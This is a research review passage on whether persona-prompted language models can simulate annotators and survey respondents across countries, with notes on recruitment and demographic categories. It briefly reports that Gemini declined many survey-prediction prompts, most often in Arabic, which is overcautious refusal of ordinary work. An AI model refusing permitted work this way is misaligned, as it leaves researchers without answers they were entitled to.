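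Maurer and colleagues also show how easily researchers can overstate group effects. They repeated an earlier POPQUORN analysis that, like Hu and Collier's, had a random intercept for each text but none for each annotator. That model treated each person's 50 or so ratings as if they came from 50 people. It estimated that people aged 25 to 29 rated comments 0.30 points lower than the comparison group, with a standard error of 0.04. When Maurer and colleagues added an intercept for each annotator, the estimate was still 0.30 but the standard error rose to 0.16. The difference was no longer statistically significant, and neither was any other group difference in the analysis.

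Hu and Collier also tried annotator intercepts and found that the persona effects hardly changed, so leaving the intercepts out may not have altered their R² values much. But those values are less certain than you would expect from the number of labels.

Random slopes are a standard way to let the effect of a variable differ between clusters of observations in a model. If each text is a cluster, the gap between women and men can be large for one comment and absent for another. *Extension of Nakagawa & Schielzeth's R2GLMM to random slopes models* (Johnson, 2014) showed how to calculate R² for such models. Variation in the gap counts towards conditional R² but not marginal R², so a reader who looks only at marginal R² could miss it.

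### Was country among the predictors?

A variable can't explain differences in a dataset where it doesn't vary, so the R² values for the seven mainly North American tasks are almost no evidence of how much country matters. The 2023 and 2025 prediction experiments can't show its effect either, because all their annotators were American, and the study of polarisation didn't test country.

EPIC, the irony dataset from five countries, is the clearest exception. Its regression included country of residence, nationality, country of birth, ethnicity, sex, age, employment and student status. Hu and Collier removed one variable at a time. R² fell most without country of residence, by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 without nationality and 0.6 without country of birth. The three country variables overlap, so when one is missing the others can partly replace it. Together they probably contribute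 more than 2.7 points of EPIC's 9.1%.

But EPIC had only 74 annotators, and a regression with many categories can fit the habits of individuals by chance. If only one annotator was born in a certain country, that country's estimated effect is simply that person's strictness. If the eight variables needed 25 coefficients and had no real connection with irony, they would still capture about 25/73, or a third, of the variation between annotators. If personal habits made up 20% of all variation in the labels, background would then appear to explain about 7%.

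Something similar seems to have happened when Hu and Collier sampled 600 ratings from Kumar and colleagues' data for another experiment. The marginal R² in the sample was 0.20, almost twice the 0.106 for the full dataset. EPIC's 9.1% may therefore overestimate how much background would explain among new annotators.

The two NLPositionality tasks have the widest range of countries and two of the three lowest values, 0.5% and 1.7%. These values are weak evidence that country hardly matters, because much of the volunteers' background information was missing and the regression may not have included country. Hu and Collier describe the persona variables only as "basic" and don't say whether country was one of them. Even if it was, most of the ratings came from English-speaking countries, so differences among the rest would add little to the total.

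Another widely international estimate is misleading for a different reason. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed the Spanish and English sexism labels from EXIST, whose annotators came from 45 countries. They report that demographic factors account for about 8% of the variance, but the calculation doesn't measure demographics at all. Their model, a logistic regression for yes-or-no labels, gave these variances:

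| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 33.72 | 78.7% |
| Individual annotators | 5.54 | 12.9% |
| Languages | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| Remainder | 3.29 | 7.7% |

The first three add up to 92.3%, and Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the other 8% to demographics and residual error. But the residual variance in this kind of logistic regression is always 3.29 (π²/3), whether demographics have no effect or a very large one.

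The same model does suggest that region can matter. Annotators in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of labelling a tweet sexist compared with those in Europe, with other recorded traits held equal. Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of White annotators. These estimates partly offset each other for Black annotators in Africa, whose odds were about 0.3 times those of White annotators in Europe. Mohammadi and colleagues gave extra weight to labels from rare groups, which can make the results depend heavily on a few people.

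Maurer and colleagues' analysis of D3CODE, which has 4,309 annotators from 21 countries, is a better test. They split the annotators into two random halves and analysed each separately. The only trait with a clear effect by itself in both halves was how much people valued care, meaning the protection of vulnerable people. No country had such an effect, but country did matter in combination with other traits. For example, being Egyptian changed the effects of age and social status, and being Chinese changed the effect of valuing equality.

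This result is evidence against large overall differences between countries, but two features of the model weaken that evidence. The model shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero. It also includes moral values, so any difference between countries that comes from those values doesn't count as an effect of country. Separately, only about half of the clear effects appeared in both halves of the data, so some of the combinations may not hold for new annotators.

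The argument from low R² values is therefore stronger against collecting only age, gender and education in yet another country than against collecting attitudes relevant to the texts, and it can't show how much countries differ. CREHate and D3CODE already have over 20 labels per text from several countries, enough to try a regression in which the gap between countries varies by text. Maurer and colleagues left out such varying effects because their models, with hundreds of predictors, already took four to 12 days each to run. A model with country and a few other variables would be much easier to fit, and researchers could run it with and without moral values to see how much of the difference between countries those values explain.

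## How well can language models simulate people outside the United States or in other languages?

Recent language models can roughly predict a country's answers to some survey questions, and they usually do better when the prompt names the country. There is much weaker evidence that they can predict how a particular person outside the United States would label a text. In one set of tests that included English comments rated in 21 countries, describing the annotator barely improved the models' predictions of individual labels. Such tests require annotator-level records, which researchers lack for most countries and languages.

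### How does the test work?

A researcher takes a text that a real person has labelled and looks up that person's persona variables. The researcher then asks a language model to label the same text twice, once with a description of the person in the prompt and once without. The personas have helped if, over many people and texts, the model's labels are closer to the real labels with the descriptions than without them.

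Suppose three Indonesians rated a comment's offensiveness from 1 to 5.

| Annotator | Own rating | Model without persona | Model with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 22, Surabaya | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Teacher, 51, Medan | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Trader, 37, Makassar | 3 | 3 | 4 |

With personas, the model correctly lowers its rating for the student but wrongly raises it for the trader. The average error is 0.67 points with or without personas. A researcher who had only the model's answers might mistake the different ratings for different people for a successful simulation.

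Only annotator-level records supply both the persona for the prompt and the label to check the answer against.

A shortage of such test data is a separate problem from a shortage of training data. A model trained on little text from or about a country may simulate people there poorly, but researchers can't find out whether it does without annotator-level records from that country. German probably lacks only the test data. German text is plentiful online, but the only German annotator-level records listed earlier are MultiPICo's irony labels, which researchers can't use to test how well a model simulates Germans' views of hate speech. Training a model on more Tamil text might improve its imitation of Tamil speakers, but researchers would still need Tamil speakers' labels to check.

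### What did the 2024 experiments find?

Hu and Collier ran this test with six models on 600 labels from each of four English datasets. The table shows the average change across the six models and the results for GPT-4, the strongest model. The measure is error in points on a five-point scale, except for irony, where it is Cohen's kappa and higher is better.

| Task | Measure | Average change with personas | GPT-4 without | GPT-4 with |
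|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (Sap and colleagues) | Error | −0.14 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Toxicity (Kumar and colleagues) | Error | −0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | Error | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Irony (EPIC) | Kappa | +0.04 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

All four average changes were statistically significant, but the weaker models account for much of them. On Sap and colleagues' data, the error of one version of Llama 2 fell from 1.70 to 0.91. Without that model, the average improvement would have been about 0.01 instead of 0.14.

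When given personas of the annotators, GPT-4 improved only on EPIC, the only one of the four datasets with annotators from outside the United States. The annotators' nationalities may have helped, but the personas also included age, sex and employment, and GPT-3.5 did worse on EPIC with them.

Personas helped most where many annotators disagreed by a small amount, as with ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and less where disagreements were larger, as with ratings of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A persona might move a model's rating from 3 to 4, but it rarely moved one from 0 to 4, which would be needed to match a strong dissenter.

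Hu and Collier got much better results with questions from the 2012 American National Election Studies survey. The answers of Tulu 2, one of the best models, explained 81% as much of the variation in people's answers as the regressions described earlier did. If the regression explained half of the variation for a question, Tulu 2's answers would explain about 40%. But when the regression explained less than 10%, the models often explained almost nothing, and most of the annotation tasks that Hu and Collier examined fall below that level.

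The survey result therefore shows that prompting can work when people's backgrounds strongly predict their answers, but it comes from one country's politics, which journalists and researchers have described extensively in English. Hu and Collier wrote that they could only speculate about questions designed for other countries, and that simulation was probably considerably weaker in other languages. They also warned that many words for identities don't translate well, and recommended testing each language separately with original material.

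### Whom does a persona prompt help?

An average improvement can hide harm to particular groups. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open models on ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy by 971 people. For each text, they compared the model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the ratings that a group of annotators had given:

similarity = 1 − distance / 4

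The distance is the share of probability that must move to make the two distributions match, multiplied by the number of steps it must move. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the model and the group were at opposite ends of the scale.

Personas improved 10 of the 11 base models, which were trained only to continue text. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, which were also trained to follow requests, 5 improved, 2 didn't change and 5 got worse.

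Persona prompts moved the instruction-tuned models' answers slightly closer to the ratings of White people and men, and further from those of Black people, Asian people and women. The loss of similarity was greatest for offensiveness ratings. Asking a model to answer as a Black annotator reduced its similarity to Black annotators' ratings by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30% of its probability one step in the wrong direction. The reduction was 0.087 for Black women.

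The next table shows why by comparing, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each group's actual average rating was from the overall average with how far the persona moved the instruction-tuned models' ratings.

| Group and task | Real difference | Change caused by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| White annotators, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
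| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Women rated offensiveness almost the same as annotators overall, but the models gave higher ratings when asked to answer as women. Asian annotators gave lower politeness ratings than average, but the models raised their ratings when asked to answer as Asian people. Occhipinti and colleagues concluded that the prompts activated stereotypes of the groups. Personas did improve the models' politeness ratings, but mainly because the models had rated all the emails as less polite than people did, and most personas happened to raise the ratings.

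The estimates for small groups are uncertain. The offensiveness data has about eight ratings per text, so the distribution of Black annotators' ratings for a text may come from one or two people. Occhipinti and colleagues also checked whether the model's most likely rating matched the group's most common one. The difference between base and instruction-tuned models remained under this simpler measure.

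The annotators were all American and the texts were all in English. Researchers could find these errors only because they had real ratings from Black, Asian and female annotators. A model asked to answer as an Egyptian or a lower-caste Indian may exaggerate in the same way, but researchers could not detect the errors without real ratings from annotators with those backgrounds.

### Whose labels do models give by default?

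When a model is given no persona, its labels may resemble some people's more than others'. Occhipinti and colleagues found that most models' labels were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar pattern for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, the models' ratings were about 0.2 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators'. The gap for politeness was about 0.15 points. Neither study found a clear default by gender.

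Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, found instead that annotators' demographics made little difference to whether a model agreed with them. They tested three models on texts from four datasets, and the estimated chance that a model agreed with one group rather than the other stayed between 46% and 55%. How much people disagreed about a text mattered far more. The models agreed more with White annotators on POPQUORN, but more with non-White annotators on the hate speech posts from NLPositionality.

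These findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because all three teams used POPQUORN. The evidence that models are closer to White annotators comes partly from repeated tests on this one American dataset, and Brown and colleagues' results suggest that the pattern may not hold elsewhere. But Brown and colleagues combined all non-White annotators into one group, which could hide a gap that affects only Black annotators.

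These studies do not establish that language models have a default nationality. Brown and colleagues used NLPositionality data from volunteers from 87 countries but compared them only by gender, race and education. Schäfer and colleagues point out that POPQUORN's racial categories are specific to American society. The category "Asian" in an American survey is almost no help in understanding how someone in Jakarta differs from someone in Tokyo.

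In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, the survey questions behind a well-known map of countries' values. The map has two scales, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. When they asked the model to answer as a typical human, its answers placed it among the Catholic countries of Europe. When they asked it to answer as an average person from a particular country, its answers moved toward that country's position on the map but did not reach it.

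### Do personas help across borders?

The closest thing to a full test across many countries uses D3CODE, whose annotators in 21 countries rated English comments. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined D3CODE with DICES and POPQUORN and tested nine models with three kinds of prompts. The first contained only the text, the second added the annotator's background, and the third also told the model to reason about how that background might affect the annotator's reaction.

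| What the model predicts | Measure | Text only | With persona | With persona and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's label | Accuracy (50% is chance) | 58.7% | 58.9% | 58.8% |
| A group's share of "offensive" labels | Squared error | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| All annotators' share of "offensive" labels | Squared error | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

Personas made almost no difference to accuracy for individuals but clearly reduced the errors for groups and for everyone together. Wang and colleagues explain this with the following formula, where *n* is the number of people whose labels are averaged and σ² is the variation that background can't explain:

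expected squared error = error in predicting the average view + σ² / *n*

Suppose σ² is 0.2 and a persona reduces the first part from 0.05 to 0.03. For one person, the total falls from 0.25 to 0.23, or 8%. For the average of 33 people, it falls from about 0.056 to 0.036, or 36%. The percentage is larger in the second case because averaging reduces the random variation, not because the persona is more informative.

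Part of the improvement may come just from personas making the model's answers vary. Without personas, the model gets the same prompt for every annotator and presumably gives the same answer each time. If 40% of people find a post offensive and the model always answers "not offensive", it estimates that share as 0%, for a squared error of 0.16. If personas make it answer "offensive" for 30% of people, the error falls to 0.01, even if those are the wrong people.

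Placebo personas, which give a model irrelevant details, could show how much of the gain comes from this. Schäfer and colleagues found that details such as a zodiac sign and a house number sometimes changed models' answers more than demographics did. But no particular sign or number had a consistent effect, so they considered the changes from demographics more systematic.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence that the models used real information about groups. Models that reasoned about the persona were better at predicting which groups were stricter overall. In one example, a model correctly predicted that a Japanese annotator would find a comment about a historically sensitive subject more offensive than most people would, even though Japanese annotators were generally less likely than others to call comments offensive. But such cases were uncommon. For groups' reactions to particular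 texts, the models predicted the direction of the difference less than four percentage points better than chance. Some of the reasoning also relied on stereotypes, such as the idea that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offence.

These scores average D3CODE with the two other datasets, so they can't show whether personas work as well for Egyptians as for Americans. They also apply only to people who read English.

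### What do country and language cues change?

In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested whether naming a country helps a model match hate speech labels from that country. They added a sentence such as "The following statement was made in Singapore" to the prompt and compared the model's label with that country's majority label in CREHate, which has labels from five countries. The added sentence describes the post, not the annotator, so it tests sensitivity to local context more than simulation of a person.

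Naming the country in the prompt improved the agreement of FlanT5-XXL, an open model from Google, with the labels from all five countries. GPT-3.5 agreed more with American, British and Australian labels than with South African and Singaporean ones. Masud and colleagues attribute this difference to the model's poor grasp of local context, but it may also be partly because the South African and Singaporean panels had the least stable majority labels, which are harder for any model to match.

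The team also tested posts in Arabic, French, German and Hindi. Naming the language in the prompt improved GPT-3.5's agreement with the existing labels in all four. The larger difficulty was getting usable answers. The table shows GPT-3.5's results on a plain question asked in the language of the posts. The researchers multiplied kappa by the share of usable answers, which penalises a model for not giving a clear yes or no.

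| Language | Usable answers out of 500 | Adjusted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| English | 498 | 0.517 |
| Arabic | 278 | 0.140 |
| Hindi | 369 | 0.018 |

Even without the adjustment, kappa would be only about 0.25 for Arabic and 0.02 for Hindi, so GPT-3.5's Hindi labels were hardly better than chance. The posts come from different datasets, so language may not explain the whole gap. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do in Hindi.

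Masud and colleagues asked the models to take on personas, such as a liberal, a Buddhist or a person with a doctorate, and label CREHate posts. They compared the answers with the majority label instead of the labels of matching annotators. GPT-3.5's kappa with the majority label was 0.61 as a liberal and 0.48 as a conservative. If real conservatives often disagree with the majority, an accurate simulation of one should score lower, so these scores can't show which persona was more accurate.

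For Hindi posts, the researchers told GPT-3.5 that an upper-caste or a lower-caste person had already judged the post, and the share of posts it labeled "hate" changed. None of the four non-English datasets breaks down its labels by the annotators' caste, religion or other background, so nobody can tell whether the change made the model more accurate.

The records needed for a proper test now exist in at least nine languages other than English, though often for very few annotators. The persona experiments described here did not use these records. The studies that had matching labels, including the one with MultiPICo mentioned earlier, used English texts.

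### How close do models come to national survey answers?

Surveys allow comparisons in many more places. In the World Values Survey, people around the world answer questions about religion, politics, work, family and morality. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 of these questions for 13 combinations of language and country: Egypt, Jordan and Morocco in Arabic; Argentina, Colombia and Mexico in Spanish; Britain, Kenya and the United States in English; India in Hindi; China in Chinese; Russia in Russian; and Canada in French.

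They asked every question in the local language in four ways: without mentioning a country, after the words "I am from Jordan", with an instruction to answer as if from Jordan, and as a prediction of how someone from Jordan would answer. The table shows the average gap between the models' answers and people's.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Answer as a local | Predict a local's answer |
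|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.341 | 0.336 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.319 | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.348 | 0.324 | 0.309 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.345 | 0.324 | 0.297 | 0.283 |

For questions with ordered answers, the gap is the average distance between the model's answer and each respondent's, as a share of the scale. A gap of 0.270 is about 2.4 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Some gap is unavoidable, because each model gave a single answer and people in a country disagree. If half of a country's respondents chose 1 and half chose 10, any single answer would have a gap of 0.5.

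For three of the four models, asking for a prediction worked better than asking the model to answer as a local, so persona prompting may understate what some models can predict about people. Translating the question without naming a country helped little, and for every model except Gemini it moved the answers slightly away from those of people who speak the language. Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction prompts, so its scores leave out many questions. It refused most often in Arabic.

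Naming the country brought the largest improvements in Jordan, Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia, and the smallest in Britain, Canada and the United States. Wedgwood and colleagues measured improvement from each model's ordinary English answer, which was probably already much closer to American opinion, so the larger improvement for Jordan doesn't mean that the models simulate Jordanians better than Americans.

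The models did best on religion, where differences between countries are large and well known, and worst on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 predicted that Indians would report far more trust than they did, and it did not predict the unusually high trust that people in China reported. It also overestimated optimism about science in Argentina and Colombia.

Abels and colleagues compared the accuracy of 12 models between countries, using 35 questions from the same survey in Colombia, Ghana, Iceland, Japan, Jordan, Moldova, Puerto Rico, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Ordinary prompts worked relatively well for countries that are well represented in training data, such as the United Kingdom, and significantly worse for underrepresented ones. The simulated answers also varied much less than people's, so a model might get Ghana's average about right while giving nearly every simulated Ghanaian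 the same opinion.

They reduced the errors with personas that described real respondents' values. They turned each respondent's answers to the questions behind the cultural map into a short description of that person's values, then had the models answer other questions as that person. This worked better than country names or demographic descriptions for most models and countries, with the largest improvements in underrepresented countries such as Ghana. Adding nationality to a persona that already included values made only a modest difference.

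This result supports collecting values as well as demographics, but it is also evidence that the models needed local data. The Ghanaian personas worked because Ghanaians had answered the survey. To make the models' answers as varied as people's, the researchers also had to adjust them with human answers to other survey questions.

### Can surveys stand in for labelled text?

The World Values Survey has advantages over annotation datasets because it covers nearly 100 countries and records each respondent's background alongside their answers. This lets researchers test descriptions more specific than a nationality. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) uses combinations such as "Chinese, Buddhist" and compares the model's answers with those of matching respondents. It also ranks questions by how much the most common answer varies between groups. On one question about immigration,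 every group had the same most common answer, so a model could match every group without using the persona.

Labelling a text takes more interpretation than answering a survey. Professionals word survey questions to prevent misunderstanding, and thousands of people answer the same few questions. An annotator has to work out who is speaking, whether a remark is a joke, and how insulting a word is where it was used. A model could correctly predict that most Jordanians consider God very important and still fail to recognise an insult in Jordanian Arabic.

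Hu and Collier tested Tulu 2 on both survey answers and text ratings from Americans. The model captured 81% of the explainable variation in the survey answers, but adding personas had mixed results on the texts. Its error fell from 1.16 to 0.92 on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, stayed at 0.84 on Sap and colleagues', and rose from 0.83 to 0.87 on politeness ratings. Since success on surveys didn't reliably carry over to labelled texts among Americans, researchers shouldn't expect it to do so in Jordan.

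Wedgwood and colleagues needed survey questions that make sense in every country, so they left out those that mention a country's own parties, institutions or local communities. This is reasonable for comparing countries, but it removes the kind of local detail that often determines whether a comment is offensive.

Survey data is still useful for finding failures. A model that can't reproduce Indians' average trust in their institutions is unlikely to predict well how Indians read an insult about those institutions. Reproducing that average would be much weaker evidence that the model could label Indian texts as Indians do.

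### Can synthetic personas fill the gap?

Another way to represent more countries is to generate descriptions of invented people in proportions that match government statistics. If the statistics show what share of Brazilians are women over 60 in rural areas, for example, a program could give the same share of its simulated Brazilians those traits. This can correct an obvious imbalance, such as a set of simulated Brazilians who all live in São Paulo and have degrees.

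Generated personas can't show how the people they describe would label anything. Suppose a researcher generates 1,000 Brazilian personas, and a model answering as each one calls a comment offensive 38% of the time. No Brazilian has judged the comment, so the researcher has nothing to compare the 38% with. Generating a million personas would make the figure more precise but no more likely to be right.

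Some synthetic personas are further removed from real people. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026), a study of simulated survey populations, includes a method in which a model receives a short description with a country added. The model invents a character with a name, age, gender, race, birthplace, appearance, experience and personality, then answers survey questions as that character. Any stereotype in the model can affect both the character and its answers.

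National statistics tend to describe age, sex, education, work and region, which only weakly predict how people label data. In Abels and colleagues' tests, personas based on demographics produced larger errors than personas based on values, and adding more personas soon stopped improving the results. Personas based on the values of a few real respondents may therefore be more useful than a very large set of demographic profiles.

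Synthetic personas are better suited to preparing a study than replacing one. Researchers could find the comments that a model labels differently depending on the persona, then give those comments to real annotators. This method would miss any disagreement the model doesn't predict, so the annotators should also label some randomly chosen comments.

### Could newer models manage without local data?

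Language models have learned from a lot of text from and about countries outside the United States. A capable enough model might predict how a Brazilian or a Jordanian would react without training on any labels from those countries. If so, the shortage of local datasets would matter less for building systems.

Wedgwood and colleagues found some evidence for this by comparing the four general models with three smaller ones built for particular languages: Jais for Arabic, Airavata for Hindi and YandexGPT for Russian. The table shows how much closer each model came to people's answers when asked to predict them. Negative numbers mean the model moved further away.

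| Survey | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic (three countries) | +0.114 | +0.036 | +0.121 | +0.088 | −0.022 (Jais) |
| Hindi (India) | +0.093 | +0.032 | +0.108 | +0.042 | +0.031 (Airavata) |
| Russian (Russia) | +0.081 | +0.023 | +0.064 | +0.032 | +0.010 (YandexGPT) |

The models focused on a particular language did worse than the general-purpose models, but they were also far smaller, so the comparison can't show that local data is useless. A fairer test would add local data to one of the large models.

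The survey's results are also public, and researchers have discussed them for years, so the models may have learned that Jordanians are religious from articles about the survey. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that well-studied cultural differences may be easier for models to recover than less documented ones. A model's success at predicting published results is therefore weak evidence that it could predict reactions nobody has recorded.

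Wang and colleagues tested generalisation more directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on D3CODE but left out annotators from Brazil and Oceania, those aged 50 or over, those whose gender was recorded as "other", and those at one level of social status. They then compared the model's predictions for these annotators with its predictions for groups included in training.

| Measure | Groups seen in training | Groups left out |
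|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for individuals (50% is chance) | 54.6% | 55.6% |
| Squared error for groups | 0.255 | 0.310 |
| Squared error for all annotators | 0.070 | 0.122 |
| Correlation with all annotators' average | 0.482 | 0.368 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model can generalise to unseen groups. But its predictions for individuals were close to chance even for familiar groups, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The other measures were worse for the groups left out, though this may be partly because there were fewer annotators per text, which makes the real averages less reliable. The results combine all the missing groups, so the score for Brazilians alone could be much better or much worse. The Brazilians in the data also rated comments written in English.

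Using larger models has not consistently solved the problem. Occhipinti and colleagues found that larger models matched people's ratings better overall, but personas helped them no more than they helped smaller models. Abels and colleagues found no clear benefit from size when the prompt named only a country, although larger models tended to make better use of detailed personas. Stronger models released since these tests may do better.

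Even if language models can simulate people outside the United States or in other languages well, researchers will need labels from those people to show this. For example, to show that a model can simulate Tamil speakers without training on their labels, researchers have to collect labels from Tamil speakers and keep them out of the model's training data.

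## Who can be recruited outside the United States, and what can they be asked about themselves?

Researchers can find annotators in almost any country, but the best-known online platforms no longer serve most of the world. Where those platforms are unavailable, researchers recruit through labelling companies, survey firms, universities, local groups and personal contacts, each of which misses some people. Questions about annotators' backgrounds need as much care as recruitment, because American categories for race and politics often don't fit other countries, and an honest answer can put an annotator in danger.

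### Which countries do the platforms serve?

Crowdsourcing platforms let researchers pay people online for small tasks. Amazon Mechanical Turk, one of the oldest, closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reported that Amazon's documentation had put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, but the company didn't disclose how many were still active. The same article cites a 2023 finding that up to 46% of the workers used AI models to do their tasks. Labels produced that way are poor evidence about the annotators whose backgrounds are recorded with them.

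Prolific, another platform popular with researchers, listed 36 supported countries in 2026. Most are wealthy countries in Europe, North America and the Pacific, but the list also includes Brazil, Chile and Mexico. It excludes China, the Arab countries, and all of Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia, so no supported country has Hindi, Indonesian or Swahili as a main language. People from unsupported countries can join if they live in a supported one, but emigrants may judge texts differently from people who stayed. According to Prolific's *Participant FAQs*, the company can't confidently verify identity documents in some countries.

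Prolific's reach seems to have narrowed. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used it to recruit 400 people from English-using countries in the Global South, 90% of them in Africa. Lee and colleagues also recruited CREHate's South African annotators through Prolific, and its American ones through Mechanical Turk. Nobody could repeat that study today through the same channels unless Prolific made an exception for people on its waiting list.

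The number of countries in a dataset can also exaggerate its reach. PRISM had participants from 75 countries. Of the 530 who returned for a follow-up, *PRISM-X* (2026), 47% lived in Britain or the United States and another 25% in South Africa, Chile, New Zealand or Mexico. The remaining 26 countries averaged about six people each. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models respond to factual errors, tried to balance its Prolific samples across languages but found too few Chinese participants.

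These gaps fall largely on places that already have little data, since Nwatu and colleagues found fewer datasets about poorer countries.

### Who is missing from an online pool?

Even where an online pool exists, some people rarely join it. *SCOOTER* (2025) recruited on Prolific for six experiments, and most participants were younger than 40 and spoke a Germanic, Romance or Slavic language.

Zhang and colleagues had similar trouble with Community Alignment. They asked a labelling company for annotators who matched each country's users of generative AI in age, gender, ethnicity and education. The company could usually invite the right mixture, but the people who completed the work did not match it. In India, 69% of the annotators were men, 74% were under 35, and 82% had finished some form of education after secondary school. Annotators over 55 struggled so much with the software that they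 needed help by video call, and they made up only 4% of the Indian group.

Annotators also had to know some English, even to judge replies in Hindi or Portuguese. The instructions were in English, and annotators had to explain their choices in English so that managers could check the work. Translated instructions and checkers who read the local language would remove the need for English, but would cost more.

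Zhang and colleagues ran a second round of recruitment for the missing groups before selecting their balanced subset. In India this reduced the share of men to 54%, but 74% of the subset had still completed education beyond secondary school. Selecting a subset can correct an imbalance only if enough people from the missing group have joined.

### What are the other ways to recruit?

The table compares some alternatives, using datasets described earlier.

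| Channel | Example | People reached | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling company | Community Alignment | 3,603 in 5 countries | Educated people who know English |
| Survey firm | Zhang and colleagues' YouGov survey | 15,000 in 5 countries | People willing to join a survey panel |
| Universities | TamilEmo | 16 Tamil speakers | Educated people, mostly schooled in English |
| Professional contacts | GENDIS | 9 in 3 countries | Graduates within reach of the researchers |
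| Local groups | IndoToxic2024 | 19 Indonesians | People whom a group considers good representatives |
| Volunteer website | NLPositionality | 1,096 in 87 countries | English readers who enjoy online tests |

Survey firms are best at matching a sample to a population. YouGov matched its samples to each country by age, gender, education and region. But each participant answered only 20 questions, whereas an annotator may label hundreds of texts. Online panels also miss people without internet access. The World Values Survey can include them because it also surveys people in person and on paper.

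Local groups can reach people who would rarely appear in a national sample, such as Indonesia's Shia Muslims. But a group's leaders may propose someone who shares their views. The companion analysis to D3CODE, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), describes a similar risk with paid annotators, who come from the social strata that do data work in their region.

Pay varies widely. An older Prolific page, *Get high-quality, 100% human data in minutes*, gives a minimum of $8 an hour, and Community Alignment's annotators earned several times as much. *GENDIS*, a 2026 dataset of YouTube comments, paid about $4.40 a day in India, $8.60 in Nigeria, and between $10.47 and $13.92 in Kenya. The work took each person 10 to 12 hours. At Prolific's minimum, an Indian annotator would have earned at least $80, which is about 18 days' pay at the GENDIS rate. The GENDIS team deserves credit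 for publishing these figures, since Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that authors often don't report pay. Very low pay will discourage many people from taking part, and pay far above local wages can make it hard for annotators to refuse an intrusive question.

### What replaces race and the liberal-conservative scale?

Words for politics and ethnicity mean different things in different countries. Australia's Liberal Party is its main conservative party, and the "conservative" annotator in ArMIS was using the word to describe his Islamic beliefs. Prolific gives researchers participants' ethnicity, but *SCOOTER* describes Prolific's categories as simplified.

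For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues chose different ethnic categories for each country, partly because India, France and Italy have little or no official data on ethnicity. They also asked everyone to place themselves on a political scale from left to right.

| Country | Categories for ethnicity | "I don't think of myself in this way" (left or right) | Declined to give a political position |
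|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | White, brown or mixed, Black, yellow, Indigenous | 16% | 12% |
| France | Immigrant, non-immigrant | 30% | 13% |
| India | Indo-Aryan, Dravidian, other | 27% | 11% |
| Italy | Italian, foreign national | 31% | 18% |
| United States | White, Black, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, other | 18% | 8% |

In Italy, only 51% of annotators gave a political position, compared with 74% in the United States. A regression on political leaning would have to leave out about half of the Italians or treat them as a separate group.

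Some of the ethnic categories are also weak substitutes. Indo-Aryan and Dravidian are language families, so an upper-caste Hindu and a Muslim who both speak Hindi at home would be in the same category. Under the French question, the French-born daughter of Algerian immigrants would be a non-immigrant, like someone whose family has always lived in France.

More specific questions, like those in IndoToxic2024, avoid this but make countries harder to compare. *D3CODE* used only widely recognised categories to keep its 21 countries comparable, and did not analyse caste or other divisions particular to one region.

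### How can one questionnaire serve several countries?

Survey organisations compromise by asking some questions everywhere and choosing others to suit a particular place or topic. The European Social Survey's *ESS Round 7 Source Questionnaire* (2014) combines a fixed core, on subjects such as politics, religion and ethnic identity, with modules that change from round to round. The European Values Study/World Values Survey's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2021 Dataset* came from two organisations that drafted their questionnaires separately but agreed on a "Common Core", so they could combine the answers to the shared questions and keep the rest for their own purposes.

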